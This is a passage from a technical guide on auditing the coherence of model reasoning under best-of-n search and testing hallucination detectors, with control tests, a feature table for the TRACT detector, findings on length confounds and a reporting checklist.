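**Comparing on the same problems** can show where a change came from. In the example, the error rate on the 116 problems with coherent outputs at both budgets was 24% with one sample and 22% with best-of-64. The higher overall rate comes from 60 other problems whose outputs were coherent only with best-of-64, of which 32 were wrong. Search therefore raised the rate by producing coherent outputs for problems the model often got wrong, not by making the already coherent outputs worse. The effect on a user is the same in either case, but a developer would look for a different remedy.

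The verifier may also give higher scores to long or neatly laid out outputs, and raters may mistake these features for coherence. **Matching length and format** means comparing outputs that fall within the same narrow length band and have similar layouts. If the difference in coherence disappears, the selection may have changed little except appearance. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies a similar check to two detectors by reporting their performance for each length quartile. Reporting both matched and unmatched results is best, because a chain with properly explained steps may have to be longer, and matching would then remove part of a real difference.

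**Removing the final answer** tests whether raters are judging the outcome. In the triangle chain that ends in 27.9, the evaluator would delete the final answer and the last sum before asking for a coherence score. If wrong outputs score higher without their answers, correctness was probably affecting the scores.

**Inserting known errors** measures how often raters miss a fault. When Park and colleagues inserted errors into reasoning chains about pictures, six models detected 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details, but far fewer of the missing steps. A model rating coherence may therefore pass chains with large gaps. The evaluator should insert errors into outputs from every budget, because faults may be harder to notice in the polished text that a verifier scores highly.

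The correction for an imperfect grader given earlier, (*q* − *f*)/(*a* − *f*), shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters pass 95% of coherent wrong outputs at both budgets, but pass 20% of incoherent wrong outputs with a single sample and 50% with best-of-64. If the true coherent shares of errors were 18% with a single sample and 58% with best-of-64, applying the 20% rate to both would raise the best-of-64 share to 75%. For the same reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against sharing one set of error rates between models without justification. The error rates are also estimates from a small checked sample, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives intervals that include both this uncertainty and that of the main test.

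**Reordering steps** is the shuffling test described earlier, which exposes raters who ignore the order of the argument. Some steps are interchangeable, such as those that compute two independent quantities, so the evaluator should shuffle steps that depend on one another.

**Repeating the grading** on a sample of outputs, without telling the raters, shows how stable their labels are. If they randomly mislabelled 10% of coherent outputs and 10% of incoherent ones, a true 43-point rise in the coherent share of errors would appear as about 34 points. A related check is to compare two independent single samples per problem as though they came from different budgets. Any difference must be noise, so if an analysis finds a "significant" one much more than 5% of the time, its intervals are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such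 a null test and cites work by Messing (2026) in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40–60% too small, so the problem may be common.

### What a hallucination detector may be reading

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, from May 2026, gives reasons for caution about replacing coherence raters with an automatic hallucination detector to save money. It tested seven existing detectors on five models and four benchmarks, with ten chains per problem, after altering the chains in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and writes it in a standard form. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce an answer. Neither changes the rest of the reasoning, and each output keeps its original label as right or wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should therefore separate the two groups of outputs about as well as before the changes.

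Some detectors fail for an obvious reason. One measures how often the ten chains give exactly the same answer, and under FORCE they all do, so its AUROC is always 0.5. The results for RACE are more worrying, because it is supposed to assess the consistency of the reasoning as well. On GPQA Diamond with Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC fell from 0.59 under REMOVE to 0.24 under FORCE, so under FORCE it usually ranked wrong chains as more reliable than right ones. On a task about tracking objects that people swap, its AUROC for the same model's chains rose from 0.55 under REMOVE to 0.76 under FORCE.

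The paper also proposes its own detector, TRACT, which uses eleven simple features of the text. The last column below follows from their definitions.

| TRACT feature | Value that suggests an error | Can shuffling the steps change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question marks per step | High | No |
| Words per step | High | No |
| Share of steps no longer than the previous one | High | Yes |
| Increase in hedging words along the chain | High | Yes |
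| Share of steps with a colon | Low | No |
| Length of the longest step | Low | No |
| Number of steps in the longest of the ten chains | High | No |
| Increase in the variability of step length | High | Yes |
| Difference in vocabulary between chains at the midpoint | High | Yes |
| Difference in vocabulary between chains at the last step | High | Yes |
| Share of steps that repeat a capitalised word from the previous step | High | Yes |

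The first three features form a "coherence" block, the next five a "structure" block and the last three a "content" block. A program puts the features on a common scale, limits extreme values and gives the features in each block equal weight. It then multiplies the coherence and content blocks by

1 − exp(−(*w* − 28)² / 100),

where *w* is the average number of words per step. At 28 words these blocks don't count at all, because the paper treats such steps as ordinary prose, in which a question may be part of a careful explanation.

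TRACT often had the same AUROC under FORCE and REMOVE, largely because it deletes announced answers before computing anything. On the object-tracking task, its AUROC was 0.84 for Nemotron-30B but only 0.45 for Amazon's Nova Pro, slightly worse than chance. More importantly, none of its eleven features checks whether a step follows from earlier ones, and five would stay the same if the steps were shuffled. If a model misread the triangle in the same way in all ten chains and wrote short, confident steps, TRACT would probably rate the answer 27.9 as reliable. The paper accepts that passing FORCE and REMOVE does not prove that a detector verifies the logic.

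Several of TRACT's features also depend on length, but none of the seven detectors in the comparison uses length alone, which could be a strong competitor. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the average length of ten answers separated right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of 0.72 for a Llama model and 0.71 for a Mistral model, while semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone reached 0.843, and a model with several more features reached only 0.858. But length was useless for narrow questions with uniformly short answers.

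Length can also distort the labels. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating sentences in the answers raised measured performance on one set of questions from 0.85 to 0.96. This happened because the labels came from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that gives long answers lower scores. When Santilli and colleagues used language models as graders instead, length alone ranked last among the methods they compared. So the advantage of length depends partly on how the evaluator grades answers.

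Not every detector relies on length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no recurring relation between length and uncertainty scores, even on a dataset where one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% for the shortest fifth of responses to 85% for the longest. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for such a relation by removing the effect of correctness from both the detector's score and the answer's length, then measuring the remaining correlation. For a Llama model, this reduced the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where some dependence on length remained.

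Detectors that read a model's internal activity can have similar problems. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites one such detector whose accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences. Before using any detector in place of coherence raters, an evaluator should therefore run it on the shuffled chains and on the chains with inserted errors.

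### Reporting checklist

A report of an audit should include:

- the main comparison and the level of correctness, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing the outputs
- the number and source of the problems, the samples per problem, the sampling settings and the verifier
- the exact coherence test, who or what applied it, and what they could see
- the four counts at every budget, and a table showing how each problem moved between categories
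- the coherent share of errors and the error rate among coherent outputs, with intervals by problem and a note of which sources of uncertainty they cover
- the error rates of raters and graders at each budget, the size of the samples used to estimate them, and whether the results include a correction
- the result of every control, including how well length alone predicts errors
- *H*, *F*, *d′* and *c* for judges or readers, with and without the reasoning
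- the smallest change that the audit had a good chance of detecting
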